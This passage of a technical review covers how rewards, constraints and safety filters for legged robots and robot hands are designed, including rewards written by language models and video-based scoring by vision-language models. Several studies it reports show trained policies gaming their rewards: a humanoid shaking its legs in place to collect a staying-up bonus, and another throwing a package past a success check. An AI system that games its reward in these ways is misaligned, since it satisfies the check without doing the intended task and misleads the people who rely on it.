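| Simulator quirk behind a number | none | false readings of the cube's speed | torques come from a network, not a formula |

Every prompt tells GPT-4 that a real robot will run the policy and asks for smooth motion in some form. Both instructions could go into a prompt for almost any robot, but they don't guarantee that GPT-4 will write a smoothness term. It wrote one for the two Go1 tasks but none for the hand.

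Each of the other rows belongs to one task. A torso height of 0.34 metres doesn't apply when the robot is on top of a ball. The hand's target speed works around a fault in how the simulator measures a spinning cube. The hint about torque weights would probably have suited running too, since the robot is the same, but Ma and colleagues put it only in the ball prompt.

They also tailored the prompts for the physics ranges. For the ball, they warned GPT-4 that the simulator treats it as rigid, while the real one is hollow, bouncy and soft. GPT-4 then chose a bounciness range of 0.4 to 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1.

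Even on a single robot, the ranges for one task did not suit the other. For running, GPT-4 varied the Go1's motor strength from 0.75 to 1.75 times normal. For balancing, it chose 0.95 to 1.05 because the prompt gave narrower bounds (0.9 to 1.1, against 0.5 to 2 for running). A Go1 whose motors have lost a tenth of their strength is within the running range but not the balancing range.

The procedure carried over from running to the ball task. Ma and colleagues used the same search settings for both and made only a small addition to the ball task's reward prompt, to describe the code format. The procedure takes only about three hours for the running task. But the paper does not report any test of whether an instruction written for one task works for another.

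### Scoring smoothness from video

An alternative to tuned penalties is to have a model watch the robot and score how well it moves. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can do this without any numbers about the robot. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, tested whether such a score could replace a smoothness penalty on a simulated humanoid. (This is a different group from the one that trained the Unitree A1 with an energy penalty.)

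Four models each rated about 100 clips from 0 to 10 for how good the gait looked. All four gave higher scores to rougher motion, as measured by joint acceleration, which the paper sometimes calls jerk.

| Model | Correlation between joint acceleration and score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | +0.82 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | +0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.71 |
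| Mean | +0.66 |

Fu and colleagues suggest that the models take large, energetic limb movements for confident walking and small, smooth ones for stiffness.

The correlation has a weakness, which the paper partly acknowledges. The clips came from only two trained policies, with mean joint accelerations of about 264 and 377. If the models preferred the rougher policy for some other reason, such as a longer stride, the pooled clips would still show a correlation with acceleration.

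In another experiment, they trained policies on a reward for an upright torso and swinging arms that ignored how roughly the legs moved. At the highest setting, these policies had nearly five times the joint acceleration of the PhySA policy (1,038 against 213), yet their average video score was almost the same (5.01 against 4.92). The evidence that these models prefer jerky motion is therefore moderate, but there is stronger evidence that their scores don't reliably detect it, which is enough to rule them out as a smoothness penalty.

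Frame rate also limits which vibrations video can capture. The clips used in training have 12 frames over 0.4 seconds, or 30 frames per second, which can capture vibrations of up to 15 cycles per second. The trembling joint in the earlier example reverses every 20 milliseconds, which is 25 cycles per second, and wobbles by only 0.7 degrees, so a model given those frames would have almost no chance of detecting it.

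### Two channels in one reward

PhySA keeps the video score but gives the job of smoothness to a separate part of the reward:

r = task reward + 0.5 × video term + physical penalties + motion prior

The motion prior rewards similarity to recorded human movement and stays the same throughout. Every 200,000 training steps, GPT-4o scores a new clip. The software keeps a running average of the scores, divides it by 10 and subtracts 0.5. A running average of 6 adds 0.05 to the reward at every step until GPT-4o scores the next clip.

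The physical penalties start with preset weights, and a correction module edits them during training. Training has four phases of 2.5 million steps. At the end of each phase, the module checks the recent logs for stability, energy use and episode reward. If stability has fallen by more than a threshold or nothing has improved, it makes one edit. It can raise the penalty on commands at the knees, remove a penalty on uneven leg swing, or remove one on the torso's balance. In the two main runs, it made an edit at three of the eight phase boundaries.

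This replaces a fixed weight with a rule for changing it, but people still chose the rule's thresholds and the list of three edits, two of which remove a penalty.

Fu and colleagues trained each channel alone, then both together, and tested the result elsewhere. They report changes in joint acceleration relative to a baseline. In the main run, that baseline is Prompt2Policy, an earlier system that also uses video scores.

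| Set-up | Change in joint acceleration | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Video score alone | +136% | 8 |
| Correction module alone | −29.8% | 50 |
| Both, main run | −59.5% | 1 |
| Both, repeated from scratch | −7.2% (p = 0.45) | 3 |
| IsaacLab simulator, nothing changed | −2.2% (p = 0.71) | 3 |
| IsaacLab, smoothness term × 50 | −1.0% (p = 0.91) | 5 |
| IsaacLab, smoothness term × 60 | −1.1% (p = 0.87) | 5 |
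| Simulated Unitree G1, original settings | +3.4% (not significant) | 3 |
| Simulated Unitree G1, corrected and tuned | −1.7% (not significant) | 3 |

A p-value of 0.45 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large almost half the time.

Fu and colleagues point out that the video term is identical at every step between clips, whatever the robot does. It therefore can't directly reward jerky motion, and the 136% rise in joint acceleration isn't proof that the robot learned to move that way for a higher video score. The term only changes how much the robot gains by staying up, and by at most 0.25 per step, while the standard reward for this humanoid gives 5 per step for staying up. It is unclear why so small a term would more than double joint acceleration. In the full system, the video term made no measurable difference. Over 30 pairs of runs with its weight at 0.2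 and at 0.8, the average joint acceleration differed by less than 0.2%.

### Smooth motion at full force

In the main run, the gain came from slower joints. Joint speed was 35% lower than with Prompt2Policy and mechanical power was 43% lower, but torque was 6% higher, which means about 12% more heat in the motor windings.

A bigger problem may be that, under PhySA, the policy seems to have locked most of the humanoid's body in place by pushing steadily at close to full force, and to have walked with the few remaining joints. This humanoid's commands are scaled torques between −0.4 and 0.4, and their average size was 0.384, yet most joints hardly moved. Fu and colleagues also report a saturation rate of 92.8%, which presumably means that the commands were at their limits that often.

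Joint acceleration can't reveal this, for the same reason that an action-rate penalty misses a stuck leg. Fu and colleagues argue that actuator wear depends mainly on joint speed and contact shocks, but they didn't measure wear. The Go2 that overheated in a smooth crouch is evidence that motor heat doesn't depend mainly on those two factors.

The episodes were also very short. In the main run, the PhySA humanoid lasted 123.5 steps on average, about 1.9 seconds. That was longer than Prompt2Policy's 78.5 steps, but it covers only the start of a walk, not a sustained gait.

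A comparison with other methods used three seeds and 2.6 million training steps.

| Method | Joint acceleration | Steps before the episode ended |
|---|---|---|
| PhySA | 693 | 74 |
| Standard reward, PPO | 933 | 127 |
| Text2Reward | 944 | 116 |
| Eureka | 1,015 | 186 |

PhySA's 26% to 32% advantage in smoothness was statistically significant here, but its humanoid stayed up for the shortest time, a little over one second. As with the Fetch arm that hardly attempted its task, low roughness is weak evidence for the method when the robot does less.

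Eureka's machine-written reward also led to a harsh motion. After 10 million steps, its humanoid stood in place shaking its legs, moved less than 3 millimetres from its starting point, and received the bonus for staying up. At 2.6 million steps, its joint acceleration was 46% higher than PhySA's.

### Why the gain disappeared

Fu and colleagues attribute the null result in IsaacLab mainly to how each simulator advances time. MuJoCo, the simulator they trained in, splits each 15-millisecond step into five smaller ones, which averages out the brief force spikes when a foot hits the ground. When they retrained in MuJoCo with a single step of a sixtieth of a second (about 17 milliseconds) and the same number of decisions per second, joint acceleration rose almost fivefold.

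If a simulator gives accelerations five times as large for similar motion, a squared acceleration penalty becomes 25 times as large. A weight copied from a simulator where it was sensible could then stop the robot from moving. Because the team retrained the policy, some of the rise may also come from motion that really was rougher, not from how the simulator measures acceleration.

Fu and colleagues report the acceleration at the coarser time step but not the gap to the baseline, so their experiment doesn't show that the time step made PhySA's gain disappear. They also multiplied the smoothness term in IsaacLab by 50 to 60 to match its size in MuJoCo, but this didn't bring the gain back. A factor of about 60 would make sense if IsaacLab's code multiplies each weight by a time step of 1/60 second, as much training code does, but they say only that they chose the factor empirically.

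A simpler possible explanation is that the fix had little benefit to carry over. In the original simulator, three runs from scratch gave a gain of 7.2%, which could easily be chance and is not clearly different from the gains of 1% to 2% elsewhere. The 59.5% gain in the main run may have been luck. Joint acceleration for PhySA policies also varies widely within the paper because training length and evaluation differ. It is 171 in the main run, 693 in the comparison with other methods and about 1,140 in the test of the video weight. A percentage gain in one of these settings is therefore a poor guide to the gain in another.

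The test on the Unitree G1, a humanoid simulated with 23 joints, changed both the simulator and the robot. The first attempt failed because of a height threshold copied from the original humanoid, not because of a problem with smoothness. The reward gave a bonus while the robot's body was at least 1.1 metres high. The G1 stands 0.793 metres tall, so it never earned the bonus and lost 10 points at every step, which meant the reward favoured falling quickly.

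Fu and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with 76.9% of the robot's standing height (0.61 metres for the G1). The bonus then applied 94.1% of the time, but the robot's motion was no smoother than the baseline's. They tried 38 combinations of settings. The best lowered joint acceleration by 4.8% with an uncorrected p-value of 0.04, but chance alone would produce about two such results in that many attempts. They also pushed the original humanoid with 50 to 200 newtons and found no significant improvement.

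The PhySA experiments did not include the G1 in MuJoCo, which would have separated the effect of the body from that of the simulator, or any tests on hardware. There is little evidence that PhySA makes motion gentler. The paper's account of what went wrong is more useful, because it shows that a single copied height inverted the reward even though no term or weight in the code looked wrong.

### Judging by preferences, images and descriptions

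Three other methods from 2026 also judge what the robot does, and all of them reuse more from one task to the next.

- Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, had a language model compare pairs of short motion records and trained a reward on its preferences.
- Sadikoglu and colleagues built ROOT, the search described earlier in which a model describes video of each trained policy in words.
- Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, had GPT-5 split a task into steps, check in images whether the robot carried out each one, and revise the reward code.

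| Study | Reused | Set by people | Measured on smoothness or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | one set of prompts, four terrains | smoothness weight for each terrain, target height | no torque or jerk in the final policies |
| Sadikoglu and colleagues | one search method, seven tasks, four robot bodies | description of each gait, prompts for each simulator, some required terms | jerk and foot force on one real robot |
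| Lee and colleagues | one set of prompts, 16 manipulation tasks | instructions for the four humanoid tasks | nothing |

### Preferences over numbers

In MAPL the language model, GPT-5-mini, receives data records rather than video. It compares two records of a simulated Go2, each covering six moments, and judges separately which one follows the speed command better, which is more stable and which is smoother. MAPL trains a neural network to predict these preferences, with one output for each criterion. The robot's reward at each step is the change in a weighted sum of the three outputs.

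For smoothness, the record contains the total change in joint commands and a count of stumbles, meaning moments when a foot slips or scrapes under strong sideways force. GPT-5-mini agreed with an expert reward on which record was smoother in 98% of 100 pairs, compared with 88% for speed and 76% for stability. The high agreement on smoothness is unsurprising, since the model mostly has to compare two totals. A model can rank smoothness reliably when it gets the right measurement, but apparently not when it gets pictures, as in PhySA.

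Smoothness also mattered for the task itself. Rewards built from speed and stability alone taught the robot almost nothing, and rewards with all three terms scored nearly twice as high as those with the best pair. This is an argument that the fix would generalize, because a search that ranks rewards by speed would then tend to keep the smoothness term.

Chen and colleagues present their prompts as independent of terrain. The wording of the three questions is, but the smoothness weight changes with terrain. They set the weights by hand, giving smoothness 0.1 on flat and wavy ground and 0.25 on stairs and obstacles, and speed 1.5 everywhere. In their tests, larger smoothness weights lowered the returns. The stability prompt also contains a target height of 0.34 metres, the same as in DrEureka's running prompt. This height presumably works for the Go2 because the Go2 is about as tall as the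 Go1.

With these settings, the policies tracked speed as well as or better than policies trained on a human-written reward, and they kept the body closer to level and to the target height. The human-written reward penalised torque and joint acceleration, which none of the three questions covers. Chen and colleagues ran everything in simulation and don't report torque or joint acceleration, so their policies could be easier or harder on the motors than those trained on the human-written reward.

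### Video descriptions, tested on a real Go2

ROOT covers the widest range of bodies, with a hopper, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, a four-legged "ant" and the Go2. It ranked first or second on task performance in all seven tasks. The method carries over to new tasks, but each one needs a new search for its reward. Each task ran in only one of two simulators, with the Go2's trot and pace in IsaacLab and its canter in the GPU version of MuJoCo, so the results don't show whether a reward still works in another simulator.

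In their IsaacLab work, Sadikoglu and colleagues use a prompt that requires the language model to include five protective terms in the reward, for orientation, body height, time in the air, footfall pattern and sideways foot spacing. The reward behind the dragging Go1 lacked posture terms like the first two. The prompt doesn't require terms for torque or action rate.

ROOT is also the only one of the three methods with hardware results. The team ran its trotting policy on a real Go2 without further training, at up to 0.6 metres per second. They compared it with Unitree's controller and a policy trained on a hand-written reward, running seven or eight trials of each. ROOT's joint jerk, measured in the strict sense, was lower than that of Unitree's controller, and its feet met the ground with less abrupt changes in force. It also stepped less often and with a more regular rhythm than either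 of the others.

This is the best evidence so far that a machine-written reward can give a motion at least as gentle as a manufacturer's, but it has gaps. Sadikoglu and colleagues claim lower jerk than Unitree's controller but not than the hand-written reward. They did not measure torque or power, and they say that slower joints don't establish lower energy use. People also chose the training physics, including friction from 0.3 to 1.2, a delay on commands and a motor model whose torque falls with speed. Those choices may explain part of the smooth transfer, as they did for the Go1.

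Video ratings of a gait can also be badly wrong. A panel of three vision-language models rated the trot of a rival method, LAPP, 3.94 out of 5 and its pace 4.17. The same policies scored 0% and 7.5% on the combined measure, on which ROOT's trot scored 86.8%. ROOT's prompts therefore tell the language model to trust the measurements when they conflict with a description of the video.

Other systems that judge robot video are not much better. Li and colleagues cite FailBench, a test of 13 detectors that use vision-language models to recognise failed manipulation. The best one reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where random guessing would score 0.5.

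### Images of a package delivery

The Reward Design Agent was tested on the most tasks, 12 with a tabletop arm and four with a simulated humanoid. Lee and colleagues used one set of prompts for all of them. The clearest case for their approach is a humanoid whose task was to walk to a package and push it gently to a target. Under the reward from a Eureka search, the robot threw the package. The throw passed the success check, so the search did not reject it.

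With the new method, the robot first succeeded by leaning its torso against the box. GPT-5 detected from the images that the hands weren't properly on the box, and rewrote the reward so that pushing counted only with both hands in contact. The success rate had already reached its maximum in the early rounds. GPT-4.1 separately rated, from video, how well the motion matched the instruction. That rating rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search, while Eureka's rating reached 0.28.

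| | Match with instruction, humanoid | Match with instruction, arm | Success, arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written reward | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Eureka | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

On the humanoid tasks, the new method succeeded 42% of the time, slightly less often than Eureka. The human-written reward succeeded 8% of the time.

The same prompts caught the robot throwing and kicking a package, which a camera can see, without anyone writing a penalty for it. Effort is harder to see on camera. The code for the humanoid gives GPT-5 access to the actuator forces and commands, and the instruction asks the robot to regulate its force so that the box moves smoothly. But GPT-5's first reward for the task uses neither the forces nor the commands. Two of its 12 terms are for smooth motion, and they concern the box's speed and rotation. GPT-4 did much the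 same with the LEAP hand.

Lee and colleagues do not report torque, power or smoothness, so the robot that pushes with both hands may still be straining its motors. The rating also comes from a model that judges video, and PhySA gives some reason to distrust such a model on motion too fast to see.

### What does carry over

The procedures carry over well. DrEureka's search worked on a quadruped and a hand, ROOT's on four bodies, and the Reward Design Agent's on 16 tasks, all with little change to the software. Requests for smoothness also carry over, and newer models sometimes add smoothness terms without being asked. Both facts support the claim that language models make robot training more general. But none of these five studies ran the same unchanged reward on two different physical robots.

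Reward numbers that have units carry over poorly from one robot to another. Suppose a robot has the Go1's proportions but is twice as long. It weighs eight times as much and its levers are twice as long, so its joints need 16 times the torque to hold the same posture. The torque penalty uses squared torque, so it is 256 times as large. In the human-written Go1 reward, the penalty for twelve joints at 10 newton-metres each is 12% of the maximum speed reward. With the same penalty coefficient, the larger robot's penalty in the same posture would be about 30 times that maximum.

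A reward term is more likely to carry over if its numbers are proportions. PhySA's bonus for staying up worked on the G1 once its threshold became a share of the robot's standing height, although the smoothness gain did not return. A torque penalty could likewise use each joint's torque as a share of its motor's maximum, which would remove the factor of 256 if the larger robot's motors were stronger in proportion to the torque it needs.

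The best example of a fix carrying over is Liang and colleagues' energy penalty, described earlier, which was written by people rather than a language model. They kept the same reward weight when they moved it from the simulated Go1 to the much heavier ANYmal.

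## Limits, constraints and written specifications in place of tuned penalties

A torque penalty needs a new weight for a larger robot or a different task, because the weight sets how much speed to give up for a given reduction in torque. A motor's safe torque limit stays the same whether the robot walks or climbs, and manufacturers often publish it. Several groups therefore set limits directly and use training to find the best motion within them.

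### One torque limit, written two ways

Researchers call this constrained reinforcement learning. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, give the standard form:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here r is the task reward, c is a cost for unwanted events, d is the budget for that cost, and γ is the discount factor.

In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) used limits to train the Solo-12, a light quadruped whose motors should not apply more than 3 newton-metres.

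A penalty subtracts w × τ² from the reward for a torque τ. As with the single joint earlier, the best torque is s / (2w), where s is the reward the robot gains from one more newton-metre. If s is 0.01 on flat ground, a weight of 1/600 gives 3 newton-metres. If torque is worth twice as much on stairs, the same weight gives 6, double the limit. Doubling the weight brings the torque on stairs back to 3 but reduces it to 1.5 on flat ground. An engineer who later raises the reward for speed also changes s and has to tune the weight again.

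With a limit, the cost is 1 in every step where the joint exceeds 3 newton-metres and 0 otherwise. At a discount factor of 0.99, the costs of a robot that always breaks the limit add up to 100, so a budget of 1 lets it break the limit about 1% of the time. A common training method maximises

reward − λ × (cost − budget)

and the software raises λ while the cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under. λ is still a weight, but nobody has to guess it. Torque below 3 newton-metres costs nothing, so the robot can use all of its permitted torque on both surfaces.

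A limit can still fail to protect the motor. The limit applies to an average, so if it were set on torque, a joint could alternate between 1 and 5 newton-metres and still meet a limit of 3. Because torque within the limit isn't penalized, a joint can also flip between +3 and −3 at every step unless another limit restricts changes in the command. A motor that can produce 3 newton-metres for a moment may also overheat if it holds that torque for ten minutes.

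The simulator adds another source of error. As and colleagues prove that the cost on the real robot can exceed the simulated cost by up to

γ / (1 − γ) × L × average mismatch

where L measures how sharply future cost depends on the robot's state, and the mismatch is the error in the simulator's prediction of the next state. At γ = 0.99 the first factor is 99, so small errors in each step can add up to a broken limit. Their remedy is to run several copies of the simulator with different physics and raise the cost wherever the copies disagree about what happens next. The policy then avoids motions that the simulator predicts poorly. They report that the resulting policies met their limits on two kinds of real robot without further training. The copies can disagree only about effects they simulate, though, so if all of them leave out gear backlash, this method adds no cost for it.

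### Cutting future reward when the robot breaks a limit

Chane-Sane and colleagues do without a budget. Whenever the robot breaks a limit, their method reduces all of its future reward, as if the episode might end there. For each limit the software computes

δ = p × min(excess / worst recent excess, 1)

and the robot keeps a share of 1 − δ of its reward from that step on, using the largest δ of any limit. Suppose a joint is 1 newton-metre over, the worst recent excess is 2, and p is 0.25. Then δ is 0.125 and the robot keeps 87.5%. Ten such steps in a row leave it with 26%. The simulation itself carries on, so the robot can still learn to recover.

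The number p sets how strict a limit is. Chane-Sane and colleagues set it to 1 for collisions of the body or knees and for foot forces above 50 newtons. For the other limits, including torque, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When they set p to 1 for every limit, the simulated robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot breaks some limit at almost every step and has no reward left to learn from. When p rose gradually for the other limits, the robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time on flat ground, compared with 8% for an earlier constrained method, and followed the speed command better.

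On the real Solo-12, four trained policies each made ten attempts at each of four obstacles, including a 24-centimetre platform about as high as the robot's body. They succeeded in 79% of attempts, and at least one joint was over the torque limit 0.5% of the time. The team then replaced the speed reward with another limit that required the robot to stay within 0.2 metres per second of the commanded speed. Success rose to 91%, and time over the torque limit rose to 1.7%.

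The method protects only against what people choose to limit, and only beyond the values they set. The trembling joint from the earlier example flips its target by 0.6 radians every 20 milliseconds, a rate of 30 radians per second, which is under the team's limit of 80. With the Solo-12's softer controller, the same flips command a torque of only 1.2 newton-metres, under the limit of 3. The trembling would exceed the joint acceleration limit of 800 radians per second squared only if the joint's inertia were less than 0.0015 kg·m².

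### A task made only of limits

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, removed the reward altogether. Their robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, has six wheeled legs that extend like telescopes, and its task was to stand up from a random pose. They described the task with five kinds of limit:

- at the last step, every joint is within 0.001 radians or 0.001 metres of its target
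- the robot does not fall
- its body does not touch the floor
- no leg swings faster than 2 radians per second
- the body ends up level.

Each limit has its own weight, λ, and the software raises the λ of any limit that the robot still breaks. The weight on falling settled early because the robot soon learned not to fall. The weight on keeping the body level rose at first and then came down once the robot had learned to do it.

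A policy trained on the first three limits swung its legs at up to 8.9 radians per second. Adding the speed limit cut the peak to 1.1, and with all five limits it was 1.7. The limits did not hold perfectly, and the body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time in simulation. On the real robot, the policy stood up from all 19 starting poses the team tried.

Ishihara and colleagues also tried five hand-written rewards, and none of them got the robot upright. This is weak evidence against rewards, because each one contained only a term for the pose and a penalty for falling. A skilled engineer would probably have added more, and the team doesn't claim that no reward could do the task. The method also suits tasks with a definite end state. Running as fast as possible, for example, has no natural limit to specify and still needs a reward. None of the five limits covers torque, so the robot could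 stand up slowly and still strain its motors.

### Shifting the weights as a limit gets close

A robot trained with limits can still break them while it learns. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it matters a great deal when a 60-kilogram robot is learning in a room. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) presents ROGER, a rule that changes the reward weights at every time step. For each limit, ROGER divides the estimated penalty by the limit and squares the result, then adds up the squares. The sum, capped at 1, is the share of the reward's weight that moves from the task to the penalties.

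With a tilt limit of 0.2 radians, the roll penalty gets 25% of the weight when the robot rolls by 0.1 radians, and walking speed gets the other 75%. The penalty's share rises to 64% at 0.16 radians and 100% at 0.2. No one has to tune the ratio, because the tilt limit is the only robot-specific number.

In simulation, a Unitree B1 trained this way reached 0.6 metres per second, the same as with a reward for speed alone, and broke a tilt limit once in 50,000 steps. A well-tuned fixed penalty kept the robot about as level, but the robot reached only 0.3 metres per second. The team then let a real B1 learn from scratch. In five trials of almost an hour each, it never fell and kept its roll and pitch under 10 degrees. After about 40 minutes it walked at 0.3 metres per second while dragging a 15-kilogram frame with slack safety ropes.

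Some of ROGER's success is due to the controller. A rhythm generator drove eight joints, and the learning software changed the generator's settings only between episodes, whereas PPO adds random noise to every command. A rhythm generator can hardly produce trembling, so the experiment doesn't show that ROGER would reduce trembling in a policy prone to it.

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong limited tilt on the real robot but tested torque limits only in simulation, where a one-legged hopper used 57% less torque on average than with the standard reward and hopped 20% farther. Their theory assumes that the best motion incurs no penalty, which is nearly true for tilt but false for torque, because a robot needs torque just to stand. The rule also penalizes torque below the limit, so it behaves like a penalty that steepens, and setting the limit too low will still make the robot move too cautiously.

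### Fewer terms through better physics

Many penalties are meant to keep the policy away from motions that the simulator gets wrong. An accurate simulator makes some of them unnecessary. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) tests this idea with a method called PACE.

The robot hangs so that its legs move freely, and for about 20 seconds all its joints sweep back and forth at rising speed. A search program then runs 4,096 simulated copies with different motor properties and adjusts those properties until the simulated legs move like the real ones. It fits four numbers per joint (inertia, damping, friction and an offset in the angle sensor) and one delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 numbers for a quadruped with twelve joints. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

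The team then trains without randomising the motor dynamics, although it still varies floor friction and pushes the robot. The reward has four terms:

- **Speed** rewards following the command.
- **Energy** charges for heat in the windings and for mechanical power, and gives back 30% of braking power on robots whose motors can recover it.
- **Touchdown** penalises fast-moving feet at landing, to prevent gear wear and noise.
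- **Collisions** penalise hitting a joint limit or bumping a thigh.

The energy and touchdown penalties start at zero and grow during training, for the same reason that other groups add penalties late.

| Robot | Mass | Energy weight | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tytan | 52 kg | 0.00016 | 6.1 km on one battery charge |
| ANYmal | 53 kg | 0.00016 | 4.1 km on one battery charge |
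| Minimal | 4 kg | 0.00128 | 20 stairs of 18 cm in 46 seconds |

The two large robots share the same reward weights. The small one needs an energy weight eight times as large because it uses far less power. This fits the earlier finding that weights with units carry over poorly between robots of different sizes.

ANYmal used 32% less energy per metre than in an earlier test by the same laboratory, which Bjelonic and colleagues credit to the policy's straighter knees. A straight leg holds up the body with little torque, whereas the crouching Go2 described earlier overheated in 19 minutes. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier test used an older ANYmal on a day 16 degrees warmer. In a stricter test with one robot and one reward, ANYmal fell while walking forward without the fitted motor properties, and a crane caught it. With them, it walked at 0.85 metres per second, as well as it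 did with a neural network model of its motors that needed more data.

The team also used PACE on ten more machines, including a Sony robot dog, two humanoids and two robot hands, but its detailed measurements cover only the three quadrupeds in the table. PACE can't represent everything that affects a robot. In a running test, ANYmal reached 4 metres per second in simulation but only 3 in reality, because the battery's current was limited to 32 amperes. Temperature and age also change the motors, so the fit slowly becomes less accurate.

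Collecting the data also poses a small risk to hardware. A lever broke in one test of a single motor with stiff control and a heavy load, and the team avoided sudden joint steps on its larger robots to protect their gears.

People wrote this reward. A language model could easily write four terms, but the energy formula is harder because it needs each motor's resistance, gear ratio and torque constant. Some of these figures are confidential for ANYmal, and a simulator's source code usually contains none of them.

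### Specifications written by language models

The closest that language models have come to writing limits for a walking robot is a study by Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*. They used signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time. One statement for their simulated robot, Google's Barkour quadruped, reads in words "over the last H steps, no joint torque exceeds 18 newton-metres". The software scores it by the smallest margin in that window:

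score = min over steps and joints of (18 − |torque|)

If the highest torque was 15, the score is +3. A single spike to 21 makes it −3, however gentle the other steps were.

GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 wrote the statements but left most of the numbers blank. In *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the group's earlier version, people wrote the statements. In both versions, software fills in the blanks using recordings of expert policies. For example, it sets the maximum tilt near the top of the range in the recordings. It also discards any statement that the experts violate more than half the time, which removes impossible demands. The scores for the remaining statements, grouped into safety, speed and gait, become the reward for PPO.

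This division of labour deals with a known weakness of machine-written rewards, since a language model that has never measured a robot has little basis for choosing numbers. But thresholds read from expert recordings also reproduce the experts' faults, so if the experts stamp their feet, the limits will allow stamping.

The team trained one set of policies with no prescribed gait, and another that had to walk, trot or bound depending on speed. It tested speeds from 0.3 to 2.1 metres per second. The table gives the range of speeds at which each policy stayed up and followed the command.

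| Source of the reward | Any gait | Prescribed gaits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 statements | all speeds | up to 1.6 m/s |
| Qwen 3.6 statements | up to 1.3 m/s | all speeds |
| Reward code written by GPT-5.5 | all speeds | up to 1.6 m/s |
| Statements written by people | not tested | all speeds |

The statements have no clear advantage over reward code here. When gaits were prescribed, Qwen's policy followed every speed but did not use the prescribed gait at 1.3 metres per second and below. Statements written by people gave the most consistent results.

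Limits don't guarantee a gentle motion either. A torque limit of 18 newton-metres, for example, doesn't prevent bouncing that takes only 10. At 0.3 metres per second, two of the policies free to choose their own gait moved their legs rapidly and bounced up and down, yet followed the command in 100% of trials. One had learned from GPT-5.5's statements and the other from its reward code.

The time window is the main difference between this logic and an ordinary reward, and it mostly made results worse. Qwen's policy with prescribed gaits succeeded in every trial when the window was a single step and in 28% when it was 30 steps. A one-step window reduces the torque statement to an ordinary margin at that moment. When the window is 30 steps, one spike lowers the score for more than half a second, which makes it hard to identify during training which command caused the spike.

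All of this took place in simulation. The study measures energy per metre but doesn't report how often the policies broke the torque limit.

A few other projects have language models write the cost function for constrained learning. *E2CFD* (2024), which describes itself as the first to do so, gives the model descriptions of the environment and task, along with the form of the original reward and cost. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) asks the model for a deliberately conservative cost function to use when learning from recordings that contain few violations.

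Few projects have tested limits written by a language model on physical robots. The closest examples are the joint-limit factor in DrEureka's walking reward and the failure rules that GPT-4 coded for the YuMi arm, but neither project used constrained training. Neither limit restricts torque, heat or impact.

### The last line of defence

Software on the robot can block harmful commands regardless of what the policy has learned. The simplest method clips the torque at a maximum. Clipping prevents higher peaks, but a joint can still push at the maximum until it overheats, or flip between maximum torque in one direction and the other.

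A filter on the commands handles flipping better but slows the robot's reactions. A simple smoothing filter that cuts off at 5 cycles per second would shrink the trembling joint's flips, which occur at 25 cycles per second, to about a fifth of their size. It would also delay ordinary commands by about 32 milliseconds, more than the Go1's existing 20-millisecond delay. A policy that never trained with that extra delay may well fall over, so it is safer to put the same filter in the simulator. Bjelonic and colleagues do the same with a different safeguard, which reduces the commanded torque to zero as a joint reaches the end of its range.

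More elaborate safeguards check several limits at once. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, 2025) put an optimiser between the policy and the motors of a six-legged robot, which then crossed snowy slopes and stairs. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, 2026) tested such a filter. At every control step, it finds the motion closest to the policy's command that respects limits on angle, speed, torque and collisions. As a joint nears its speed limit, the permitted acceleration shrinks towards zero.

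They tested it on a Unitree H1 humanoid whose walking policy was trained with Chane-Sane and colleagues' method. The table shows how many times per second the robot broke each limit.

| Limit | Simulation, policy alone | Real H1, policy alone | Real H1, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 3.14 | 8.97 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 0 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Joint angle | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

The real robot exceeded the torque limit used in training, and violations nearly tripled from simulation to hardware. One likely reason is that the real H1's mass differed from the manufacturer's description by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of its weight. The filter uses the same imperfect model but corrects it with a running estimate of outside forces. That estimate probably lags when a foot lands, and Muraccioli and colleagues think the lag contributes to the remaining speed violations.

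The filter did much less for the walking itself. In 200 simulated trials at high speed, the unfiltered policy lasted a median of 2.6 seconds before it broke a joint limit or its legs collided. Clipping the torque did not change this. With the filter, the robot broke no limits but fell after about 3 seconds. A policy left free to break the limits lasted about as long before falling.

On a robot arm, filtering out the harmful part of a command can be enough to save the task. Muraccioli and colleagues started a Kinova arm in a pose that its policy had not been trained from. The unfiltered policy drove a joint past its limit and triggered a safety shutdown, while the filtered policy stayed within the limits and kept going.

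The power cut-off acts after all of these have failed. It saved the motors in DrEureka's faulty runs, but those runs still scored zero. It protects a heavy robot less well, because a humanoid that loses power in mid-stride falls, and the fall can break parts that would have survived if the motors had kept running.
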